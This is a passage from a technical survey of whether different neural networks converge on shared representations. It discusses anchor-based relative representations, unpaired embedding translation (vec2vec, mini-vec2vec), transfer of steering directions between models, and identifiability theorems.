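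The two readings of the collapse conflict less than they seem to. Both accept that vision and language models share coarse structure, and neither reports fine agreement. But Koepke and colleagues hold that convergence to a shared representation requires fine agreement, so they see no evidence of such convergence. Shi and colleagues treat the collapse as the result of one criterion at one scale and regard global convergence as an open question.

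Their own ordering still supports part of the stricter reading. Models that agreed on all distances would also agree on every list of neighbours, however large the collection. The vision and language models in these tests disagree on neighbours, so they have not reached the representation that the Platonic hypothesis describes. Approximate agreement is harder to rule out, because small differences in distance can change most of a query's ten nearest neighbours when millions of items crowd around it. But the Pythia pairs, which also differ slightly, lost almost no agreement as the set grew, so small differences between networks do not always cause a large drop.

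Larger models may nevertheless be moving towards agreement on fine detail from a very low starting point. The experiments so far could easily have missed this, since a score of 0.008 over 1,024 queries amounts to only about 80 shared neighbours. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring how agreement changes with model size at several values of $k/m$, the share of the collection that each neighbour list covers. If the trend weakened steadily as this share fell, the extra agreement of larger models would be about broad categories. If it persisted at small shares, they would also be converging on detail.

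## Translating and steering between models

Model stitching trains a layer between two models to test whether one can use the other's representations, which a similarity score does not show. However, Smith and colleagues showed that such a layer can connect networks that rely on entirely different information. Other experiments limit what the connection can do, or what its designers know when they build it, so that success depends more on the models themselves.

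### Shared landmarks

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, did away with the trained layer. They choose a set of inputs that both networks can process, called anchors, and describe every other input by its similarity to each anchor. If $e_x$ is the vector that a network assigns to input $x$, and $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the anchors, the relative representation of $x$ is

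$$r(x) = \left(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}), \dots, \cos(e_x, e_{a_m})\right),$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose one network places an input at (1, 0) and two anchors at (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 0 and 0.6. A second network, whose space is turned by a quarter circle, places the same three inputs at (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the cosines are again 0 and 0.6. The list also has one number per anchor whatever the width of the layer.

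A decoder or classifier trained on one network's relative representations can therefore be applied to another's without further training. Moschella and colleagues tested this with autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder rebuilds it. When the encoder and decoder came from different training runs, the average error over four image collections was 8.2, compared with 2.8 for pairs trained together. With ordinary vectors, mismatched pairs had an average error of 100.6.

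The method also worked across languages, though less well. A classifier learned to tell good Amazon reviews from bad ones in English, then classified reviews encoded by separate Spanish, French and Japanese language models. Its F1 scores were 83, 78 and 66 per cent, compared with 90 in English. With ordinary vectors, these three scores were between 44 and 54.

Swapping encoders reduced accuracy more on fine distinctions than on broad ones. A classifier built for one vision Transformer scored 92 per cent on twenty broad classes of small photographs, and between 77 and 84 per cent with encoders from other networks. On ImageNet's thousand classes, accuracy fell from 79 per cent to between 31 and 48 per cent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of pictures differ and twenty classes are easier to tell apart than a thousand. The losses also varied a good deal with the architectures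 involved.

Words can be matched between two models even when the models differ in which words they place close together. Moschella and colleagues used 300 anchors to compare about 20,000 words in two older collections of word vectors. A word's closest counterpart in the other collection was nearly always the word itself, but only about half of each word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both collections.

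### What pairs give away

Anchors have to be pairs, so to compare an English model with a Japanese one, Moschella and colleagues needed English sentences matched with their Japanese translations. Maiorca thinks these known correspondences are what reveals the geometry two networks share.

Relying on known pairs can also make two models look more alike than they are, especially when researchers use the pairs to fit a map. Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that with few inputs, a linear map can match almost any two arrangements. Even a map that works on new inputs may stretch one space considerably to make it resemble the other.

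Without pairs showing which vector in one set corresponds to which in the other, a method can use only how each set is arranged. If it still matches the vectors correctly, the two arrangements must be similar, and irregular enough to fit together in only one way. Success without pairs is therefore stronger evidence of shared structure than success with them. Failure is less informative, because two models could spread their inputs evenly over a sphere in exactly the same way, and no method could then identify the right rotation among many.

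In the simplest case, called blind matching, every item in one pile has a partner in the other. Let $S^A_{ij}$ be the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ in model A, and $S^B$ the same for model B. One looks for the pairing $\pi$ that makes the two tables of similarities agree best:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

Suppose a vision model gives pictures of a cat and a dog a similarity of 0.8, the dog and a lorry 0.2, and the cat and the lorry 0.1. A language model has three unlabelled words, P, Q and R, with similarities of 0.7 for P and R, 0.2 for P and Q, and 0.1 for Q and R. Each possible matching is scored by multiplying the corresponding similarities and adding the products. Matching P to the dog, Q to the lorry and R to the cat gives the highest score, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.61. Swapping the cat and the dog gives 0.60, while any matching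 that misplaces the lorry gives at most 0.31. Blind matching therefore identifies the odd one out easily, but it separates similar things only if the two models agree closely on small differences.

*It's a (Blind) Match!* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) addressed this problem for vision and language. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes that paper's solver as matching small sets of vectors. Larger sets are harder to match because the number of possible pairings grows so quickly, from 3.6 million for ten items to more than two billion billion for twenty. Success on a small set is also limited evidence of agreement. A few categories are usually far apart, as the lorry is from the cat, so matching them requires only the coarse agreement between vision and language that Koepke and colleagues also found.

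### Translating text without pairs

Jha and colleagues set themselves a task in which the two piles come from different texts, so that no vector has a partner in the other pile. They worked with text encoders, models that turn a whole passage into one vector and that search engines use to find passages with similar meanings. Their method, vec2vec, learns a function $F_1$ that takes vectors from encoder 1 to encoder 2, and a function $F_2$ that goes back. Both pass through a shared intermediate space. Training combines four requirements:

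- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real ones. Separate networks learn to tell the two apart, and the translator learns to make this impossible, both in the target space and in the shared space.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and straight back to its own encoder's space should come out unchanged.
- A vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back should also return to where it started. This is cycle consistency, with the loss
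$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert F_2(F_1(x)) - x \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_y \lVert F_1(F_2(y)) - y \rVert^2.$$
- The inner products between translated vectors should fit those in the target space.

Cycle consistency alone would not be enough. A translator that swapped the regions for texts about cats and texts about dogs could still map every text back perfectly. Wrong translators like this one can be ruled out only if they put the texts in the wrong arrangement. When Jha and colleagues left out any one of the inner-product loss, the cycle loss or the comparison in the shared space, accuracy for one pair of encoders dropped from 91 per cent to zero.

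The translators were trained on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. In each test, a translator received the vector of a new text, and its output counted as correct if the nearest of 8,192 real vectors in the target space belonged to the same text. The table gives the range of accuracies over pairs of encoders. A backbone is the pretrained network on which an encoder is built. The last column shows the results without translation.

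| Test texts and encoders | Candidates | vec2vec | No translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, different backbones | 8,192 | 82–100% | 0% |
| Natural Questions, same backbone | 8,192 | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets, different backbones | 800 | 53–100% | 0% |
| Medical records, different backbones | 8,192 | 1–60% | 0% |
| Medical records, same backbone | 8,192 | 46–100% | 59–100% |

The first row is the main result. It is remarkable because guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. Standard matching algorithms also failed on these encoders, even though Jha and colleagues gave them both encoders' vectors for the same texts. The second row provides little evidence about convergence because three of the five encoders are built on BERT, and their spaces are already so similar that they need no translation.

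The medical records are a harder test of the claim that the geometry is universal. If one encoder's space were a rotated copy of another's, a translator that had learned the rotation from Wikipedia would work on any text. The translator lost most of its accuracy on the records, and for some encoders with the same backbone it did worse than leaving the vectors untranslated. For most pairs with different backbones, the right record still ranked on average among the closest 400 of the 8,192, so the translation usually landed in roughly the right area. Medical records are so similar that picking out the right one requires fine detail.

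CLIP was the other weak case. Jha and colleagues translated between ordinary text encoders and the text side of CLIP, with accuracy of 0 to 35 per cent into CLIP's space and 0 to 72 per cent out of it. They also used translated caption vectors to search 5,000 photographs. The matching photograph was among the first 16 results for 23 per cent of captions, compared with 75 per cent for CLIP's own vectors and 0.3 per cent by chance. This connects a text-only encoder to images, but it relies on the link between text and images that CLIP had already learned from matched pairs.

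Training was also unreliable. For encoders with unrelated backbones, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. This is acceptable if one can identify a good run without pairs, for example by its training loss. Choosing runs by their matching accuracy would use the pairs that the method is meant to work without.

Their conclusion, the "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis", is that networks with the same objective and modality share a structure from which one can learn to translate between them without paired examples. This is stronger than the original hypothesis because it says a working translation can be learned, but it is much narrower in scope. All the encoders had been trained to place passages with similar meanings close together, so their agreement on which passages are similar is partly a result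 of that training.

### A rotation in ten minutes

A network trained against opponents can learn a very complicated function, and vec2vec might have needed one. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, showed that it did not, at least for the same five text encoders without CLIP. His method finds its own landmarks:

1. Centre the vectors in each space, scale them to the same length, and sort each pile into 20 clusters.
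2. Match the two sets of cluster centres by blind matching, as in the example of the cat, the dog and the lorry.
3. Describe every vector by its similarity to the matched centres, which now serve as anchors. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times and join the descriptions, so that a few bad matches do little damage.
4. Pair each vector in the first space with the average of the 50 vectors in the second whose descriptions are most similar, and fit a rotation to these makeshift pairs.
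5. Apply the rotation, look for new partners among the nearest vectors, fit again, and repeat 50 to 100 times. A last round of clustering corrects the result slightly.

The final map is an average of rotations, so it is linear but not strictly a rotation. It identified the right vector among 8,192 in 96 to 100 per cent of cases for every pair of encoders, including those on which vec2vec did worst. The method needed fewer than 60,000 texts and took less than ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. For one pair of encoders, Dar had to use 30 clusters because with 20 the method often settled on a poorer solution, with about 90 per cent accuracy.

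Dar takes this as strong evidence for a universal geometry. The simplicity of the map supports him, since a rotation can't align spaces whose distances differ greatly. But the matching score overstates the agreement. After the last step, the average cosine between a translated vector and its true target was between 0.49 and 0.71, or an angle of roughly 45 to 60 degrees. In 768 dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a vector can miss its target by 50 degrees and still be closer to it than to 8,191 others. Both blind methods also assume that the two piles contain the same kinds of text in similar proportions. Clusters found in a pile of tweets would have no counterparts in a pile of medical records.

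### Directions that change the output

Being able to recognise a text after translating its vector to another model does not show that the other model would use the vector in the same way. Murphy and Brostow tested this by comparing directions that make a model more likely to produce a given word.

A language model gives each word $t$ a score by taking the inner product of its final-layer vector with an output vector $u_t$. To find the corresponding direction at an earlier layer $\ell$, one asks how a small change to that layer's vector $h_{\ell,p}$ at position $p$ in the text affects the final vectors $h_{L,p'}$ at that position and later ones, on average over many texts:

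$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p' \ge p} \frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right], \qquad v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

The vector $v_t$ is the direction in which a small push at layer $\ell$ most increases the score of word $t$. The J-space of a layer is the set of these directions for all words.

Murphy and Brostow compared the J-spaces of 23 language models from five families on 1,456 words, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance. Agreement rose with depth from 0.50 to 0.78. With shuffled words it was only 0.002, but the proper baseline is much higher. The output vectors $u_t$ alone agreed at 0.64, and models with trained output vectors but random intermediate layers agreed at 0.57. The trained layers account for the rise from these baseline scores to 0.78. Simple statistics of which words occur together do not explain this rise, because removing their influence lowered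 the late-layer score only to 0.72.

Agreement grew with model size up to about a billion weights and then levelled off. Neighbour overlap also rose with size, by an average of 0.068 for each tenfold increase across models from 160 million to 32 billion weights. That average does not show whether overlap keeps rising among the largest models.

Murphy and Brostow next tested whether directions could be moved between models. They fitted a rotation from one model's J-space to another's on 6,000 words and applied it to 300 others. Adding the rotated direction for "dog" to the second model should make "dog" more likely, and should also raise "puppy" more than "carburettor". They compared the changes in some 2,500 other words with the changes produced by the second model's own direction for the same word. The rank correlation for the rotation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late layers,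 in both cases 92 per cent of the correlation for the best linear map (0.85 and 0.78). A rotation between the models' ordinary activations did about as well, at 0.81, so J-space has no clear advantage for moving directions between text models.

It did better with images. Murphy and Brostow showed Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, two photographs of a dog side by side. They then added a direction from a language model, such as "elephant" minus "dog", to Qwen3-VL's representation of one photograph. In 92 per cent of tests, Qwen3-VL named the new object for that photograph only. But Qwen3-VL had been trained on images and text together, which may be why the two are aligned.

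### Classifiers that never saw a word

Nineteen vision Transformers avoid this problem. They were trained only to classify ImageNet photographs into a thousand numbered classes, so their J-spaces have one direction per class instead of one per word. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on nearly 600 class names, excluding close relatives of the 120 classes they used for testing. A language model's direction for a class name raised the score of the right class in all 437 combinations of models, and transfer from vision models to language models also worked.

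The log-odds of the class rose by 3.10 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 22. The classifier's own direction raised the log-odds by 13.5, so the transfer achieved 23 per cent of the possible effect, and transfer the other way achieved 20 per cent. The gap is far larger in odds, since a rise of 13.5 multiplies them by about 700,000. The best linear map did little better than the rotation, at 27 and 23 per cent. So a rotation can transfer most of what a linear map can between these models, but neither can transfer very much.

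About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes. The intended class gained more than all the related classes in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. After translation, a direction for one breed of dog therefore mostly represents dogs in general, with some information about the breed.

People chose the categories, here from WordNet, a database of English words. This is a possible objection, as with other supervised classifiers. However, the labels were only numbers and did not indicate that class 200 resembled class 201 more than class 800. The classifiers had to learn such relations from the photographs, and the rotation works on unseen classes only because these relations partly match those in text.

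Other results strengthen the objection. Murphy and Brostow also examined 14 self-supervised DINO models by training a simple classifier on top of each. The models' ordinary representations agreed with the language models, with a neighbour overlap of 0.215, but their J-spaces reached only 0.140, less than the 0.174 found after randomising the DINO layers. CLIP's image encoders lost most of their J-space agreement once the contribution of its text side was removed. The video encoder V-JEPA 2, which learned without labels, did align with other video models, but only through a classifier that other researchers had trained on named actions. Agreement in J-space may therefore depend on training some part of the system to give answers in human categories.

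The method also cannot find a concept that people lack. Each direction belongs to a word or a labelled class, so the comparison would miss a distinction that two models share but no language names, of the kind that Pierucci and colleagues describe. Of the 1,456 words in the main comparison, 939 are nouns, and the rest are verbs, adjectives and adverbs. All are common enough for every model to treat them as a single token, which leaves out technical terms and most names. The tests with photographs used only names of objects, which are probably the easiest concepts for vision models and language models to share.

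Murphy and Brostow calculated directions for seven behavioural traits from chat models' whole replies, then moved them between model families using a rotation of ordinary activations fitted only on words. On average, the moved directions had 57 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. The rotation therefore carries more than vocabulary, although all these models had learned from human text how people behave.

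## Arguments and theorems that predict agreement

Murphy and Brostow transferred directions between image classifiers and language models that shared no training data, but such experiments do not explain why the models should agree. Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect agreement. Later work proves that simplified learners agree, under assumptions that real networks only partly meet.

### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

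The first argument for agreement is that fewer representations can serve a long list of tasks than a short one. Huh and colleagues take this from Cao and Yamins, who call it the contravariance principle. Huh and colleagues count both next-word prediction on web text and contrastive training as many tasks at once.

Adding a task can never enlarge the set of adequate representations. But even with many tasks, the set need not shrink to a single representation, because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear change. If a representation $h$ serves every task through linear layers on top, so does $Vh$ for any invertible matrix $V$. More tasks can therefore determine what information a representation contains without determining its geometry.

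The second argument is about capacity. If one representation is best for the training objective, a large model is more likely than a small one to be able to express it. Large models of different designs should then end up near the same optimum, while small ones approximate it in different ways. The argument assumes that there is a single best representation. If many are equally good, a larger model can reach more of them, so size alone is no reason to expect agreement. If the models have different objectives, the same representation must also be best for each objective.

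Huh and colleagues' third argument, simplicity bias, addresses which of many possible solutions a network learns. They argue that networks favour simple fits to the data, partly because of explicit penalties such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, and partly because of training itself. They also expect the bias to grow with network size. However, the representations $h$ and $Vh$, each with its matching top layers, compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't distinguish between them, though a preference for small weights can. Gradient descent also doesn't always find the simple construction. For example, the skull network that Kumar and colleagues trained produced a symmetric picture without using symmetry in its hidden layers.

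Huh and colleagues support each argument with earlier work, but none of their experiments tests one argument separately from the others. The existing models they compare differ in size, data and skill all at once, and all three arguments predict that better models will be more alike.

### The kernel of an ideal contrastive learner

Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation would be in an idealised world consisting of a sequence of discrete events. Each modality maps each event to an observation through a fixed one-to-one function, so every event has exactly one picture and one caption, which no other event shares. Let $P_{\text{co}}(a,b)$ be the probability that two observations from nearby moments are $a$ and $b$, and $P(a)$ the overall probability of $a$.

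A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell whether they come from nearby moments (positive pairs) or from independent draws (negative pairs). If $q$ is the share of positive pairs in its training data, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a pair is positive:

$$\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid a,b)}{P(\text{negative} \mid a,b)} = \frac{q\,P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)P(b)}.$$

The learner estimates the logarithm of these odds by the inner product of its two vectors. With unlimited data and perfect training, its kernel is therefore

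$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P_{\text{co}}(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The second term is the same for every pair.

If observation is one-to-one, it only relabels the events, so two pictures occur together as often as the events behind them, and so do the matching captions. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is therefore the same in both modalities, and the two kernels differ by at most a constant. That constant cancels out of every squared distance $K_{aa}+K_{bb}-2K_{ab}$, so a learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on captions learn the same distances.

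Suppose a world has two events, a dog and a lorry. A pair of nearby observations is two dogs with probability 0.4, two lorries with probability 0.4, and one of each with probability 0.1 in each order. Each event has an overall probability of 0.5, so the PMI of an event with itself is $\log(0.4/0.25) = \log 1.6 \approx 0.47$, and its PMI with the other event is $\log(0.1/0.25) = \log 0.4 \approx -0.92$. Both learners arrive at these values, plus their constants.

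Whether suitable vectors exist depends partly on the constant. If there are as many positive as negative pairs, the constant is zero, and the two vectors would each need a squared length of 0.47 and an inner product of −0.92, which is impossible. If five of every nine pairs are positive, the constant is $\log 1.25$. The squared lengths become $\log 2$ and the inner product becomes $-\log 2$, which one-dimensional vectors of about 0.83 and −0.83 can match exactly. No constant would help if events seldom recur, with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, because the squared distance between the two vectors would have to be negative. Huh and colleagues prove that exact vectors exist when each event recurs near itself often enough, a condition they call somewhat strict.

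### When a caption covers two events

Now split the dog into a spaniel and a terrier, which look different in pictures but which every caption calls "dog". The probabilities for nearby pairs are:

| | Spaniel | Terrier | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Terrier | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Lorry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The spaniel and the terrier each have an overall probability of 0.25, and the lorry has 0.5. For captions, the four dog entries add up to 0.4, so the caption learner is back in the world of two events. The kernels, without their constants, are:

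| Pair | Picture kernel | Caption kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel and spaniel | log 2.4 | log 1.6 |
| Spaniel and terrier | log 0.8 | log 1.6 |
| Spaniel and lorry | log 0.4 | log 0.4 |
| Lorry and lorry | log 1.6 | log 1.6 |

The squared distance between the spaniel and the terrier is $2\log 3 \approx 2.2$ for pictures and 0 for captions. Between the spaniel and the lorry, it is about 3.2 for pictures and 2.8 for captions. Captions that named the breed would narrow the gap, but more captions of the same kind would not, since each learner is already at its own optimum. Both learners still place the spaniel closer to the terrier than to the lorry, which resembles the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues measured in real models.

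The derivation assumes that observation is one-to-one and that events are recorded equally often in both modalities. Neither assumption holds in practice, and the second fails because writers and photographers choose what to record. The proof applies to contrastive learners, but most models in the 2024 comparison of vision and language are not contrastive. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive learners also pick up co-occurrence, but the proof does not cover them.

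### Colours from pixels and from words

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colour. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours from CIFAR-10 photographs and sorted them into unordered bins, so that the numerical closeness of two colours could not influence the result. They then counted which colours occurred within four pixels of each other and computed the PMI for every pair. Treating a high PMI as a short distance, they placed the colours in three dimensions to match these distances as closely as possible.

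For language, they took 20 colour words and put each into three short sentences, such as one saying that something is that colour. They ran the sentences through two text models, one trained contrastively and one trained to fill in missing words, and arranged the words by the distances between each model's vectors. They rotated, shifted, scaled and, where necessary, mirrored each arrangement to fit CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal numerical differences look about equally large to people.

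The arrangements of colours derived from pixels and from words both roughly matched the human one. Huh and colleagues show this in plots without a score, so it is hard to say how close the match is. The pixel result also involves no trained network, so it shows that co-occurrence in images contains the arrangement, not that a vision model learns it. Colour is a favourable case because it has only three dimensions and a few dozen words cover it fairly well. Still, the text model trained to fill in words is not a contrastive learner, so its agreement with the human arrangement suggests that the idea extends somewhat beyond the proof.

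### When equal outputs imply equal representations

A different line of theory asks when training determines a representation up to a simple map, a property called identifiability. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that many common models have it up to a linear map. The result covers models that give answer $y$ to input $x$ with probability

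$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))},$$

where $f(x)$ is the last-layer representation and $g(y)$ the output vector of a class or token. Ordinary classifiers and most language models have this form.

Suppose two such models, $(f,g)$ and $(f',g')$, give every answer the same probability on every input. Dividing by the probability of one fixed answer $y_0$ and taking logarithms removes the sum:

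$$f(x)^\top\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)^\top\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big).$$

If the representations have $M$ dimensions, pick $M$ answers for which the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix $L$. With $L'$ defined in the same way for the second model,

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x).$$

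One matrix therefore converts the second model's representation into the first's for every input.

The theorem assumes diversity, meaning that the representations span the whole space and so do the differences between output vectors. This requires more answers than dimensions. GPT-2 easily meets that requirement, with about 50,000 tokens. A ten-class network with 64 units before the output does not, because the differences between ten vectors span at most nine dimensions. The theorem also covers only the last layer of models with the same inputs and answers, so it doesn't apply to comparisons between a vision model and a language model. Even where it applies, two models with identical outputs may score poorly on mKNN or CKA.

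*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out that Roeder and colleagues relate two learned representations to each other, not to the true variables behind the data. The Platonic hypothesis needs a link to those variables, which the 2024 paper tries to establish for an assumed data-generating process.

### Nearly equal outputs

Real models never have exactly equal outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal outputs, as measured by the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, do not guarantee similar representations.

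A clock face can illustrate their construction. Model A has six classes, with output vectors pointing to 12 (cat), 2 (dog), 4 (horse), 6 (lorry), 8 (ship) and 10 (plane). It represents each picture by a vector of length one that points to the correct class. Model B is the same, except that the dog and lorry classes swap positions, and so do their pictures. No linear map turns A's arrangement into B's, because any linear map that keeps the other four classes in place keeps every vector in place.

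If the output vectors have length 2, both models give the right class a probability of about 54 per cent. At length 20, that probability is over 99.99 per cent. The outputs are then almost identical, while the representations are exactly as different as before. The outputs still differ in the tiny probabilities given to wrong answers. For a picture of a cat, A's next most likely classes are dog and plane, and B's are lorry and plane. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives such small probabilities almost no weight.

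Two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training score with different representations. Nielsen and colleagues found classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 that performed similarly but had quite different representations, apparently for this reason. They also defined a stricter distance between models, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, and proved that models close by this distance have similar representations up to a linear map. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. Language models probably have less room to differ in this way, because many next words are often plausible and a good model has to get their probabilities right too.

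Only experiments can show how often real models fall into the gap. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) defines a version of identifiability that tolerates a small error and reports that it holds in off-the-shelf pretrained models. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, could then resolve the remaining linear ambiguity.

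### How noise in training can select one solution

Identifiability leaves the matrix $V$ undetermined, and similarity scores depend on $V$. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) describe a case in which training itself resolves this ambiguity. They study deep linear networks, whose trainable layers only multiply by matrices. Two networks of different depth and width learn the same target from different invertible linear transformations of the same inputs. Fixed invertible matrices before and after the trainable layers represent the rest of a larger network.

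Almost all perfect solutions are unaligned, since one can insert $V^{-1}V$ between any two layers. But stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from small random batches, does not treat these solutions alike. To a first approximation, it minimises the error plus a small multiple of the average squared gradient of single examples. The effect is visible in a network with two weights that computes $w_2w_1x$ and has to learn $4x$ plus random noise. With $r$ the error on an example, the squared gradient is

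$$4r^2x^2\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

The weights 1 and 4 fit the target as well as 2 and 2 do, but the bracket is 17 for the first pair and 8 for the second, so SGD drifts towards the balanced pair. In larger layers, the same effect determines how much the weights stretch each direction. Ziyin and Chuang prove that every layer of one network then matches every layer of the other up to rotation and scale.

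*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), which states an earlier version of the theorem, notes that all the solutions compute the same function and so have the same capacity and simplicity. Ziyin and Chuang therefore argue that none of the previously proposed mechanisms causes the agreement. They are right if simplicity is a property of the function, but if simplicity includes a preference for small gradients, their result is an instance of Huh and colleagues' third argument.

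The theorem is exact, but its conditions are far from those in practice. Real networks are nonlinear, and pictures and captions are not invertible transformations of each other. The two networks must learn the same target, which a classifier and a language model do not. The noise in the target must be independent of the input. Ziyin and Chuang note that perfect agreement fails if the remaining error depends on the input, as it usually does in a real network. Without noise, $r$ would be zero at every perfect solution in the example, and nothing would favour the balanced one. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the best solution of the modified objective.

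### What the procedure and the objective decide

Shi and colleagues prove that another training procedure leaves the difference in place. They consider a linear autoencoder, which encodes an input as $Ex$ and reconstructs it as $WEx$, and train it by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. Gradient flow never changes the imbalance

$$C = EE^\top - W^\top W,$$

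so the random start determines how much the encoder stretches each direction. For a single direction with encoder weight $e$ and decoder weight $w$, perfect reconstruction means $ew = 1$. An initial imbalance of 1.5 then leads to $e^2 = 2$, and one of −1.5 to $e^2 = 0.5$. Suppose one run starts with imbalances of 1.5 and −1.5 in two directions, and another run with the reverse. On data with equal, uncorrelated variation in both directions, their CKA is $2/4.25 \approx 0.47$, however much data they see.

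Either weight decay or sharing weights between the encoder and decoder removes this freedom. In preregistered tests of the autoencoder without either, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs agreed in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, shared weights or very small random initial weights, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples. The failure to agree does not contradict Ziyin and Chuang's result, because their proof depends on noise that gradient flow lacks.

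Ordinary networks are nonlinear and train with finite steps, often with momentum, and the theorem's predictions held for them only in part. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a larger collection similar to CIFAR-10, and compared the nine numbers that feed the output. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances and neighbours. The researchers had predicted that runs would not reliably agree on neighbours without weight decay, but all 96 pairs still did.

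A second theorem concerns the objective. Two contrastive learners see data from one small, finite world. One minimises InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss, and its kernel converges to the matrix $K_\star$ that generated the data. The other minimises the spectral contrastive loss, and a squared distance $D$ in the first learner becomes

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

in the second, where $t$ is the temperature, a constant that sets how sharply the data favour similar pairs. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order survives, so the learners share all neighbours and spanning trees, but the proportions do not, and CKA stays below 1. The idealised learners of Huh and colleagues agree on all distances partly because they share an objective.

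The proof assumes a finite set of inputs, balanced frequencies, enough capacity and a perfect minimum. In simulations that met these conditions, none of 96 pairs of networks ranked all the distances among eight test inputs in the same order after training on up to about 270 million examples, but 94 did after 17 billion. Networks trained on 500,000 CIFAR-5m images did not show this pattern. All 64 pairs with different objectives disagreed even on which inputs were neighbours, and a fitted curve removed a median of only 15 per cent of the mismatch left by a straight line. Changing the objective therefore did more in these networks than nonlinearly rescale a common set of distances.

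### World models with a smallest form

The theorems so far compare vectors, whereas *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) compares the hidden states that a learner needs to predict its surroundings. A transducer is a simplified world model that has hidden states, receives actions, and produces observations with certain probabilities. One example outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while the action is "continue", and repeats its last output when the action is "stay". Two states are enough for this, but a transducer with four could behave identically. Merging its states in the right pairs, without changing its behaviour, gives the two-state transducer.

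If every transducer with a given behaviour reduced to the same smallest form, learners of that behaviour would share at least this structure. Earlier work had shown that this holds for some kinds of transducer and not for others. Cifuentes asked whether it still holds when two learners' predictions differ slightly, and found that the answer depends on the kind:

- **Standard transducers** need not have a common form. For one simple behaviour, no single transducer serves as a reduction of all the others, even if one allows any error short of the maximum.
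- **Linear transducers** keep their state in a vector and update it by matrices. If the behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions, the smallest transducers for all sufficiently similar behaviours map linearly to a common one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.
- **Predictive transducers** have states that contain nothing about the future beyond what the past observations reveal. Their smallest form merges all histories that lead to the same predictions. It is stable only if the two behaviours stay close after every possible history, including very unlikely ones.

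The last condition is hard to meet. Cifuentes constructs behaviours that differ arbitrarily little but whose smallest predictive forms stay far apart, because the behaviours diverge completely after one rare history. Models trained on finite data are likely to differ most in such rare cases, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies did on rare constructions.

Applying these results to neural networks requires assuming that the networks contain transducers of the right kind. Cifuentes cites experiments that found predictive states inside small Transformers, but knows of none that found linear transducers, and expects them mainly because networks compute with vectors. The result for linear transducers also covers only the smallest ones, and a trained network may keep far more state than its predictions require. Both learners must predict nearly the same observations under the same actions, so the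 results don't apply to a vision model paired with a language model. Within those limits, the learners share a set of distinctions that matter for prediction, which is closer than a table of distances to what the natural abstraction hypothesis describes.

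## Varying the data, the objective and the architecture

Most theorems that predict agreement assume that two learners share their data, their objective or both. Existing pretrained models usually share some of each but differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show which shared factor makes them agree. Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed can't show this either, because they share every factor. Several groups have therefore tried to change one factor while keeping the others fixed.

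### One language per model

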